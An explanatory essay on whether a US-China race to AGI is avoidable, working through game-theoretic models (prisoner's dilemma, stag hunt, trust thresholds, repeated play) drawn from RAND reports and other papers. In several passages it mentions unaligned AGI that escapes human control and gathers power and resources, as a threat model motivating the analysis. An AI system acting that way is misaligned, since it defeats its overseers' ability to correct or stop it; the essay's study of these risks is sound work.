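# Is a race to unaligned AGI avoidable? How perceived danger and first-mover payoffs shape national choices

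## What is the race to AGI, and why do some call it unavoidable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, including military and economic work. The race to AGI is the competition to build it first. Companies take part, but governments worry most about the contest between the United States and China. Some influential people in American politics and technology believe the US must win this contest, even though a system built hastily might escape human control. A stronger version of this view is that neither country could stay out of the race even if it wanted to.

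### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, require only that it can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses a stricter definition that requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many arguments for racing to AGI are about superintelligence, because the people who make them expect AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.

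An AI system is aligned if it acts as its designers or users intend. Unaligned AGI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it might gather power and resources because those help with almost any goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing when its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. It also gives up some safety, because speed leaves less time and money for reducing risk. Restraint means a slower, safer pace, or a pause. Ordinary technological rivalry is not racing in this sense. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observed that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without rushing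 to build superintelligence.

First-mover advantage is how much better off a country is if it builds AGI first than if its rival does. It might consist of influence over technical standards, new markets, diplomatic leverage or military strength. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead, one big enough to let a single state impose its will on all others.

### A little game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. A commuter who would rather sit than stand on the train, and rather stand than miss it, might score the three outcomes 2, 1 and 0. Only the order of the numbers matters here. When the outcome depends on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because the player has to average over the possible outcomes.

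A dominant strategy is a choice that beats the alternatives whatever the others do. For example, wearing a seat belt is better whether other drivers are careful or reckless. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

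*Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a case from Thomas Hobbes that can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma. Two people promise to help build each other's houses. Suppose each must decide whether to keep the promise before seeing what the other does, with payoffs that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses for this kind of game. If both help, each gets 2. If both break their word, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the cheat gets 3. Someone who expects help does better by cheating (3 against 2), and so does someone who expects to be cheated (1 against 0). Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by helping. Hobbes's remedy was a government that punishes promise-breakers, but no such government rules over the United States and China.

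In a coordination game, each player does best by keeping the bargain if the other keeps it. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. A stag is worth 2 to each hunter. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, worth 1, and a hunter left waiting for the stag gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. A hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave, so talk and reassurance can help in a way they cannot in the prisoner's dilemma.

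### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the argument for it in a form its supporters would recognise. It has four premises:

1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
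4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The conclusion is that a government should race because racing is good for its own country. Whether an American victory would be good for the world is a separate question that is harder to settle.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest statement of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological gap in the Gulf War, when a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and that even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them first. (The later discussion of the prize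 covers how plausible this is.) He fears defeat because a dictator with superintelligence could run a police force of obedient machines and never face a coup or revolt, which might make the dictatorship permanent.

Aschenbrenner's claim about China is a forecast. In 2024 he thought the Chinese leadership had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and he expected an extraordinary effort once it did. He argued that the effort would be competitive because China could already make usable AI chips, had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States has, and could steal American algorithms from poorly guarded laboratories. These are reasons to think China could race, but he infers that it would from how he expects any government to react to the same prize.

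The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it at the top of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*. It asked Congress to provide multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give the project priority for supplies. The Commission defined AGI as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, but attached no condition about keeping such a system under control. The commissioners approved the annual report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

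Industry leaders have made similar arguments. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in October 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

Few of these people deny the danger. Aschenbrenner uses it as a reason to hurry. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months during the most dangerous period to work on alignment and still be ahead, while a country with a two-month lead could not. Other supporters add that slowing AI down would also slow safety work, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a good answer to this second argument. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it, so they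 reach every level of capability having done less safety work. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead, but his argument applies only to a country that gets far ahead, and he himself regards a close race as the most dangerous case.

### From "we should race" to "the race cannot be avoided"

The four premises, if true, support racing against a rival that is racing or soon will be. They do not show that the race is unavoidable, since both governments might prefer to stop if each could count on the other to do the same. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who opposes racing, has described a camp among people worried about AI safety who argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side should build it first.

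To get from the recommendation to inevitability one needs a further premise: restraint must be worse for each state *whatever the other does*. Racing is then a dominant strategy for both, and any agreement to stop gives each side a reason to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racing view with these payoffs for one country, and the rival's are the mirror image:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
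|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference. Racing is the better choice in both columns, so the two countries end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the neighbours' problem.

Most of the rhetoric about the race concerns the right-hand column. Hunter Ash, who describes himself as very far from an AI safety advocate, wrote in a post reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026): "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." He argues that a state can deter an attack by building nuclear weapons and leaving them unused, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If the other side builds it in secret and keeps it aligned, retaliation is impossible. That may well be right, but a stag hunter whose partner walks off is also left with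 nothing, and the stag hunt still has a stable cooperative outcome. Players can fear being left behind in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so that fear doesn't show which game the race is.

They differ in the left-hand column, which shows whether a government that was sure of its rival's restraint would still want to race. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because a few months' lead could be worth so much that either side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built more would have gained very little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first cheat gains enormously. This is a serious argument and it addresses the right comparison, but it assumes that the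 cheat ends up in control of what it has built.

The table also shows which changes to the payoffs would matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that a race is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Racing still dominates, because holding back while the rival races scores 0. The payoff for a two-sided race would have to fall below 0 before either side had reason to hold back against a racing rival. Even then, each side would still want to race against a rival that held back, because 4 beats 3. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the ground that AGI may not bring a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is strictly correct, but racing now ties with restraint against a restrained rival and still beats it against a racing one, so a government with any doubt about the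 other side would race. Restraint is the better response to a restrained rival only if racing alone is worth *less* than 3. Counting the danger of racing alone would be an obvious way to lower that payoff further, since a country that raced alone could lose control of its AGI just as a country in a close race could.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark's objection concerns that cell. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against Amodei's coalition strategy, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He argues that an American dash for AGI virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He also believes that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it, so whoever finishes first will have an AGI that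 nobody controls. When the Commission published its Manhattan Project proposal the following month, he repeated the objection in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), adding that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research and could rapidly improve itself.

The argument depends on the claim that AGI will come before anyone can control it. In support, Tegmark argues that companies train language models not to *say* harmful things, which is different from giving them good goals. He adds that nobody had published a plan for controlling hybrid systems that join language models to memory and other tools, which is what he expected the first AGI to be. This is an informed judgement, and he doesn't estimate the odds. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion, also without giving odds. They point out that anyone who thinks superintelligence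 could defeat a superpower's armed forces has to accept that losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it, so the size of the expected payoff is itself a reason to fear the technology.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt national safety standards, press ahead with "tool AI" that people can control, and keep AGI off the market until its makers can show that it is safe, much as regulators do with new drugs. Each government would do this for its own sake. If he is right that whoever builds AGI will lose control of it, this makes sense even without a treaty, because a country gains nothing by triggering the disaster.

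### Why a frightened state might race anyway

The usual counterargument is that racing can be rational despite the danger if the alternative is worse. For a government convinced that its rival will race, the alternative is an AGI built by that rival. One reader who replied to *The Hopium Wars* thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less eternal authoritarian rule.

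Some invented numbers show how far the rejoinder reaches. Let a country's leaders score a world without AGI at 0, victory at +50, defeat at −50 and catastrophe at −100. Suppose they believe that a country racing alone has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a two-sided race has a 60% chance, with even odds of victory or defeat otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
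|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −70 |
| Country races | −10 | −60 |

If the rival races, these leaders should race too, even though they think catastrophe more likely than not. Staying out leaves them with a 40% chance of a catastrophe they did nothing to cause and a 60% chance of defeat. So the rejoinder is correct, and Tegmark's argument is not enough to keep a frightened government out of a race that has already started. But the same leaders should hold back if the rival does. This is a coordination game, and with these numbers racing is the better choice only if they think the rival is more than 50% likely to race. If they fear defeat more and score it at −80, that threshold falls to about 31%. A greater fear of losing makes trust harder to sustain, but it does not change the left-hand column, so it can never turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma.

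Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and they decline to say what a state should do if one were. They add that a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to follow. On that view, predicting that a race is unavoidable could help cause it.

Whether the race can be avoided therefore depends on what leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, about the size of the payoff for reaching AGI first, the likelihood and severity of a catastrophe, and what the rival will do.

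## When does racing pay for two evenly matched countries?

Abraham and colleagues measure the prize for arriving first and the danger of catastrophe on one scale, so that a government could compare them directly. Their model has two identical countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk (racing). Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI whatever pace each chooses, so two restrained countries are still competing, only more slowly and safely. They also assume governments set the pace and companies follow.

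### The payoffs and the threshold

The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A. The other gets a smaller payoff, B, which is still positive because it can adopt the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, its chance rises to 1 − x and the other's drops to x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c when AGI arrives. This loss covers an AGI that escapes control, the use of AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict.

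Each country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival holds back. A country that races instead of holding back changes its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The part before the cost is the racing gain:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

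The gain from racing, g, is the increase in the country's chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. A country benefits from racing against a restrained rival if g is greater than c.

Now suppose the rival races. Racing lifts the country's chance of winning from x back to 0.5, which is again worth g. It adds no danger, because the rival's racing has already brought the cost c on both of them. So racing is better by g, however large c is. (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a broader claim on this kind of cancellation, that the size of the danger never deters a race; the later discussion of dangerous technologies takes it up.)

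If g exceeds c, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, so their chances return to 50% each and they end up worse off by c. If c exceeds g, they are in a coordination game, in which each should match what the other does.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The racing gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the payoffs for a small and a larger danger are:

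| Country | Rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 66 | 51 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 35 |
| Holds back | Races | 34 | 19 |

When c is 10, a country gains 6 by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back. When c is 25, a country with that trust loses 9 by racing, so it should hold back. If it expects its rival to race, however, it should race too, because its payoff is then 35 instead of 19. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma and think the race to superintelligence is one.

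The value of racing depends on how much it improves a country's odds of winning as well as on the size of the prize, though people often argue from the prize alone. In this example, the gap between winning and losing, g, is 80 points, but racing is worth only 16 because it raises the odds of winning from 50% to 70%. If it raised them to 55%, it would be worth 4. Even if racing guaranteed victory over a restrained rival, it would be worth only half the gap, because a country that holds back alongside its rival still has an even chance of winning. The odds are different for a country that is well ahead or well behind. If coming second were better than coming first, as it might be when imitation is easy, g would be negative and neither country would want to race.

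Fear of losing matters more here than in the previous section's invented example, where it could never create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the leaders come to value second place at −30 instead of 20. (Abraham and colleagues keep B above zero, but only the gap between A and B affects the choice.) The gap is now 130 and g is 26, so a danger of 25 is no longer enough to make restraint stable. When both sides held back in the earlier example, nobody built AGI, so nobody could lose, but in Abraham and colleagues' model somebody still builds it, and each restrained country faces a 50% chance of defeat that it could reduce by racing. An agreement to stop is therefore easier to keep than an agreement to go slowly, at least for countries whose main fear is coming second.

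### How much trust restraint needs

A government rarely knows what its rival will do. Abraham and colleagues don't work out how confident it has to be before it holds back, but the answer follows from their table. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Racing gains the country g whatever the rival does. It costs the country c only if the rival would have held back, because a racing rival brings on that cost anyway. The expected cost of racing is therefore qc, and holding back is better if

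q > g/c

With g at 16 and c at 25, the country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 64% likely to do the same. If it puts that chance at 70%, holding back is worth 47.7 on average and racing 46.2. At 60%, racing is the better choice, worth 44.6 compared with 43.6 for holding back.

This makes the line between the two games less important than it looks. A country that puts c at 17 is in a coordination game, but it has to be 94% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and few governments are that sure of an adversary. If c is 32, twice the gain from racing, a 50% chance that the rival will hold back is enough. If c is 100, the country should hold back even if it thinks the rival is 80% likely to race. So leaders need to believe that the danger far outweighs the gain from racing, or have good reason to trust each other.

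In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) find similar zones of trust in a model of two companies. Each company advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if the other does. But each thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and learns of a rival's stop only after a delay. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two sane companies are unlikely to race forever, and this becomes even less likely as trust grows.

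In one of their illustrative cases, disaster would take one unit of time to arrive, on average, and news of a stop would take two. Their formulas then put the boundaries between the zones at about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is sane. These are much lower than 64% because the stakes are much higher. A race that never stops is certain to end in disaster, while two companies that stop keep their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh say the players could also be states, such as the United States and China. If they are right about how high the stakes are, restraint requires surprisingly little trust in the rival.

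### Likelihood and severity

The cost c is an expected cost, so it combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A 25% chance of losing 100 points and a 5% chance of losing 500 both come to 25, and a leader who counts in averages should treat them alike. With g at 16, the likelihood at which restraint becomes stable depends on the severity:

| Severity of catastrophe | Likelihood at which c equals g | Likelihood at which even odds of restraint are enough |
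|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 64% |
| 100 | 16% | 32% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 2% |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same division in a simpler model, in which nobody builds superintelligence if both countries hold back, and a country that tries alone is sure to build it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once doom is 50% likely. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author, who teaches philosophy, considers nine conservative because doom means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

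By that reasoning, a leader who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may have reason enough to want an agreement, contrary to the popular objection that only people who think catastrophe more likely than not have any. But severity has no natural unit. Two leaders who accept the same evidence about the likelihood of catastrophe will still disagree about the race if one regards the end of humanity as 99 times as bad as victory is good and the other regards it as only twice as bad. New evidence on how well people can control AI may change the likelihood without resolving that disagreement.

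Abraham and colleagues treat the danger as independent of the prize, which they list as a limitation of the model. This limitation is important because if Katzke and Futerman are right that a bigger prize also means a bigger danger, A − B and c rise together, and doubling both leaves g/c unchanged.

### Leaders who see different dangers

Suppose the two leaders now disagree about c, with one putting it at 10 and the other at 25, while both put g at 16. The less worried leader races whatever the other does. If the more worried leader knows this, she should race too, because she would get 35 instead of 19, although she would much prefer that both held back. More fear would not change her choice, because even at c = 100 she would lose 16 points by holding back against a rival who is sure to race. Only a change in the less worried leader's view could help, and the more worried leader would have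 to know about it.

Her uncertainty about the rival's view can have the same effect. If she thinks there is an even chance that the rival puts c at 10, she can be at most 50% confident that he will hold back, which is below the 64% she needs. She then races even if he is as worried as she is. This is why Abraham and colleagues want a *common* assessment of the risks and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

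*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies how far such suspicion can spread between two governments. Each would almost certainly prefer that neither armed, but each knows only its own preferences, and there is a small chance that the other would arm regardless. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is that both arm with certainty.

Their argument also applies to the race for AGI. Suppose each leader's private estimate of the danger, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 35, and the gain from racing, g, is 16. Only leaders who put c below 16 want to race whatever the rival does, and they make up 5% of the possibilities. Nobody can therefore be more than 95% sure that the rival will hold back, and at 95% a leader who puts c below 16.8 should race too. This raises the share of racers to 9%, which makes leaders less confident that the rival will hold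 back, so more of them race. The share climbs to 13%, 17%, 21%, 27%, 34%, 47% and 76%, and then to everyone. Both countries end up racing even though the average estimate of c is 25, well above g.

If the estimates lie between 15 and 45 instead, the same process stops with about 8% of leaders racing, and the rest can hold back as long as they expect each other to. Whether the spiral takes hold therefore depends on how many leaders are just above the threshold, where a small loss of trust is enough to make them race. The spiral also requires leaders to reason through ten steps of what each thinks the other thinks. Real leaders may stop sooner, and after two or three steps only about one in eight would be racing. Still, when the danger and the gain are close in size, suspicion can grow from very little.

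Talk can break the spiral even when nothing enforces a promise and every government has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström explain this with three types of leader. A "very tough" leader arms whatever the other does, a "normal" one arms only when almost sure that the other will, and a "fairly tough" one prefers to copy the other side. A peaceful message gives the best chance that the rival holds back but leaves some doubt about what it will do, while a hawkish message removes the doubt but makes the rival more likely to arm. The fairly tough leader cares most about avoiding a mismatch and so sends the hawkish message, while the very tough and normal leaders both send the peaceful one. The messages therefore carry some information, and if very tough leaders are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

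Talk cannot produce cooperation when both countries know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so how useful summits and hotlines are in the AGI race depends on whether most leaders believe that c exceeds g.

### Is a second racer as dangerous as the first?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is always the best response to a racing rival because c is the same whether one country races or both do. They note that future work could change this assumption. If two racers are more dangerous than one, the results can change completely.

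Suppose a single racer causes an expected loss of 10 and two racers cause 30. A country that races alone gets 66, and mutual restraint gives 60, as before. But a country facing a racing rival gets 34 if it holds back and only 30 if it races too. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Both would like to be the only racer, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, with a fixed c, it would require strange conditions, such as restraint making a country more likely to be first. With a rising c, chicken requires only that the second racer adds more danger than g.

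If one racer lowers each country's payoff by 25 and two lower it by 45, holding back is better whether the rival holds back (60 versus 51) or races (19 versus 15). A country that understood this would stay out of the race even without a treaty. For this to hold with a severity of 100 and g at 16, the second racer would have to raise the probability of catastrophe by more than 16 percentage points. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one if competition makes both sides abandon precautions that a lone racer could still take.

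A restrained country has a 30% chance of beating a racing rival and building the lower-risk kind of AGI, but Abraham and colleagues still apply the full penalty for danger to both countries in that case. If the penalty applied only when a racing country built AGI first, a restrained country would reduce the danger by continuing to compete at a careful pace. With the same A, B and x, racing would dominate only for a danger below about 23, and restraint would dominate above about 53. This assumes that the arrival of a safe AGI would prevent harm from the loser's unsafe one, perhaps because the loser gives up or because the winner's system can defend against it, but nobody knows whether it would.

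### When the choice comes round again

Governments can revise their AI policy every year, and repetition often makes cooperation easier. But it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma if both sides know which round is the last. Each side will race in that round because it has no future cooperation to lose. Restraint in the round before therefore earns no reward, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, patient players can hold back for fear of losing the other side's cooperation later.

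AGI differs from the usual repeated game because its arrival ends the contest. Abraham and colleagues therefore let p be the probability that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. When it does arrive, the countries get the payoffs already described. Until then they collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress in each round:

- H for each country if both hold back
- R for a country that races alone, and L for its restrained rival
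- M for each country if both race

The expected number of rounds before AGI is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.9 means nine rounds of interim returns and a p of 0.5 means one.

Take first the case in which each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × (g − c) < H − R

The left side is the net gain from racing when AGI arrives, divided by the number of rounds a country expects to wait for it. The right side is what a country earns in each of those rounds by holding back with its rival instead of racing alone. There are four possibilities:

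| | Restraint earns more in the meantime (H > R) | Racing alone earns more in the meantime (R > H) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing gain exceeds danger (g > c) | Restraint is stable if AGI is far enough away | Restraint is never stable |
| Danger exceeds racing gain (c > g) | Restraint is always stable | Restraint is stable if AGI is near enough |

For example, let g be 16 and c be 10, and let restraint earn 1 point more per round than racing alone. The country would gain 6 by racing when AGI arrives, so it needs more than six rounds of the extra point to offset this. Restraint holds if the chance of AGI in each round is below about 14%, so it fails if AGI is likely to arrive soon. Now let c be 25, and let racing alone earn 4 points more per round than restraint. Racing costs the country 9 when AGI arrives, which outweighs the extra earnings only if the wait is short. Restraint holds if the chance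 of AGI in each round is above about 31%, so in this case a nearer AGI favors restraint.

Abraham and colleagues list a distant AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but their inequality supports this only when the prize (g) exceeds the catastrophe (c). The closer AGI comes, the less the interim returns from racing matter and the more the choice resembles the single decision between prize and catastrophe. Leaders will then find it harder to wait if they think the prize is bigger, and easier to give up the interim returns if they think the catastrophe is bigger, because fewer of those returns remain. News that AGI is close could therefore start a race or stop one, depending on what leaders already believe about the danger.

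The assumption that the probability p is the same whoever races is hard to defend, because it means two countries racing at full speed wait as long for AGI as two that are holding back. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model competing companies whose safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

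If racing brought AGI sooner, Abraham and colleagues' model could favour restraint. Suppose every pace earns 5 points per round, with c at 10 and p at 0.9. Mutual restraint is worth 60 plus nine rounds of 5, or 105, and racing alone is worth 66 + 45 = 111, so a country does better by racing. But if a single racer lowers p to 0.8, the expected wait falls from nine rounds to four, and racing alone is worth only 66 + 20 = 86. The country gives up five rounds of steady gains to reach a more dangerous AGI sooner. An impatient government could still prefer to race, since it would value a prize in four rounds more than the same prize in nine. Abraham and colleagues leave out both effects by fixing p.

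### Punishing a country that races

Countries can also make their choices depend on what happened before. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium under this threat if

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (H − M) > (1 − p)g + p(R − M)

When interim returns are the same at every pace, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. A country that breaks the agreement gets better odds for only one round, because its rival then races too and the odds return to even. The advantage matters only if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p. The breach also starts a race that ends with both countries incurring c.

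So the threat can sustain restraint in what would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once. With g at 16 and c at 10, it works as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 62.5%. If that chance is 10%, a country that cheats can expect to gain 1.6 points and lose 10. This is probably the best reply to the claim that a prisoner's dilemma makes the race unavoidable, because restraint remains possible even when the gain from racing is larger than the danger.

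The threat of retaliation depends on two conditions that may not hold. First, the other country has to notice the breach in time. A "round" therefore lasts as long as it takes to detect a secret acceleration and catch up. If that takes three years and AGI might arrive in two, the threat comes too late. Second, the threat has to be credible. After a breach is caught, both countries would be better off forgiving it and returning to restraint than racing for ever, and a country that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. With equal interim returns, it would gain 6 if AGI arrived during the round in which it raced, and lose nothing otherwise.

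Interim returns can also work against the agreement. Abraham and colleagues stress that when AGI is far off, restraint is stable as long as H exceeds M, meaning that two restrained countries earn more in the meantime than two racing ones. That condition may not hold, because faster AI progress brings better products and higher growth, so two racing countries might both do well until AGI arrived. Suppose mutual restraint earns 5 per round, mutual racing 6 and racing alone 9, with c at 10 and p at 0.9. Permanent restraint is then worth 105, and breaking the agreement 108.3. Over a long wait, the extra point per round from mutual racing adds up to nearly as much as the loss from the catastrophe.

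### Danger that builds up over time

In all these calculations, the catastrophe can happen only when AGI arrives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, is more pessimistic about repeated play but finds a different route to cooperation. Root models the United States and China in a sequence of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

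Abraham and colleagues found that repeating the game could help, which conflicts with the result from Root's model, built at the same institution. A likely reason is that countries in Abraham and colleagues' model can respond to a breach only by racing, while those in Root's can attack each other. In a repeated game, a country that expects to fall behind next year may want to strike this year. Root's result therefore deserves more weight if sabotage or war is a realistic part of the contest.

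In the previous example, breaking the agreement was worth 108.3 and keeping it was worth 105. Suppose that each round of racing also carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe with a severity of 100, whether or not AGI arrives. This lowers the return from each round of racing by 2 points, so mutual racing earns 4 instead of 6 and racing alone earns 7 instead of 9. Breaking the agreement is now worth only 90.3, less than the 105 from keeping it, so restraint is stable. A single danger at the end did not make restraint stable, but a small danger in every round does, because racing countries face it repeatedly. Over a long wait for AGI, the profits of racing still add up, but the risks add up faster.

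A second model by the same pair of economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supports Root on this point and goes further. In the model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety, and generally becomes more likely the further ahead it gets. If the companies pause, the risk remains until safety catches up. As in the mutual racing example above, the companies' profits rise if both advance together, so they have a steady incentive to continue.

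Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes, depending on the level of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. In the middle range, both are equilibria, as in a coordination game. When the risk is high enough, restraint can be an equilibrium but a race at full speed cannot. Abraham and colleagues' model lacks this last outcome because racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, however great the danger. The difference comes from how a rival responds when one company pauses. The rival moves into the lead, and the danger then depends on how far it pushes ahead. A leader that fears disaster will eventually stop for its own sake. The company that paused can count on this, so pausing doesn't simply give its rival the prize.

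This restraint weakens when companies keep their best systems secret. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can react, and the more tempting it is to race ahead.

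## How does being ahead or behind change the choice?

Two evenly matched countries have the same incentives. A country with a lead has less reason to cut corners on safety, because it will probably win anyway, while a country that is behind may see cutting corners as its only chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race, which includes this trade-off between skill and caution.

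### How a lead buys caution

Each team in the model has an AI-building capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams, so when h is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

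If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by h, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and h is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which makes winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which it would prefer to the 0.4 it gets from losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.6. If h were 1, a leader with the same lead would choose a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

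Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (h) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

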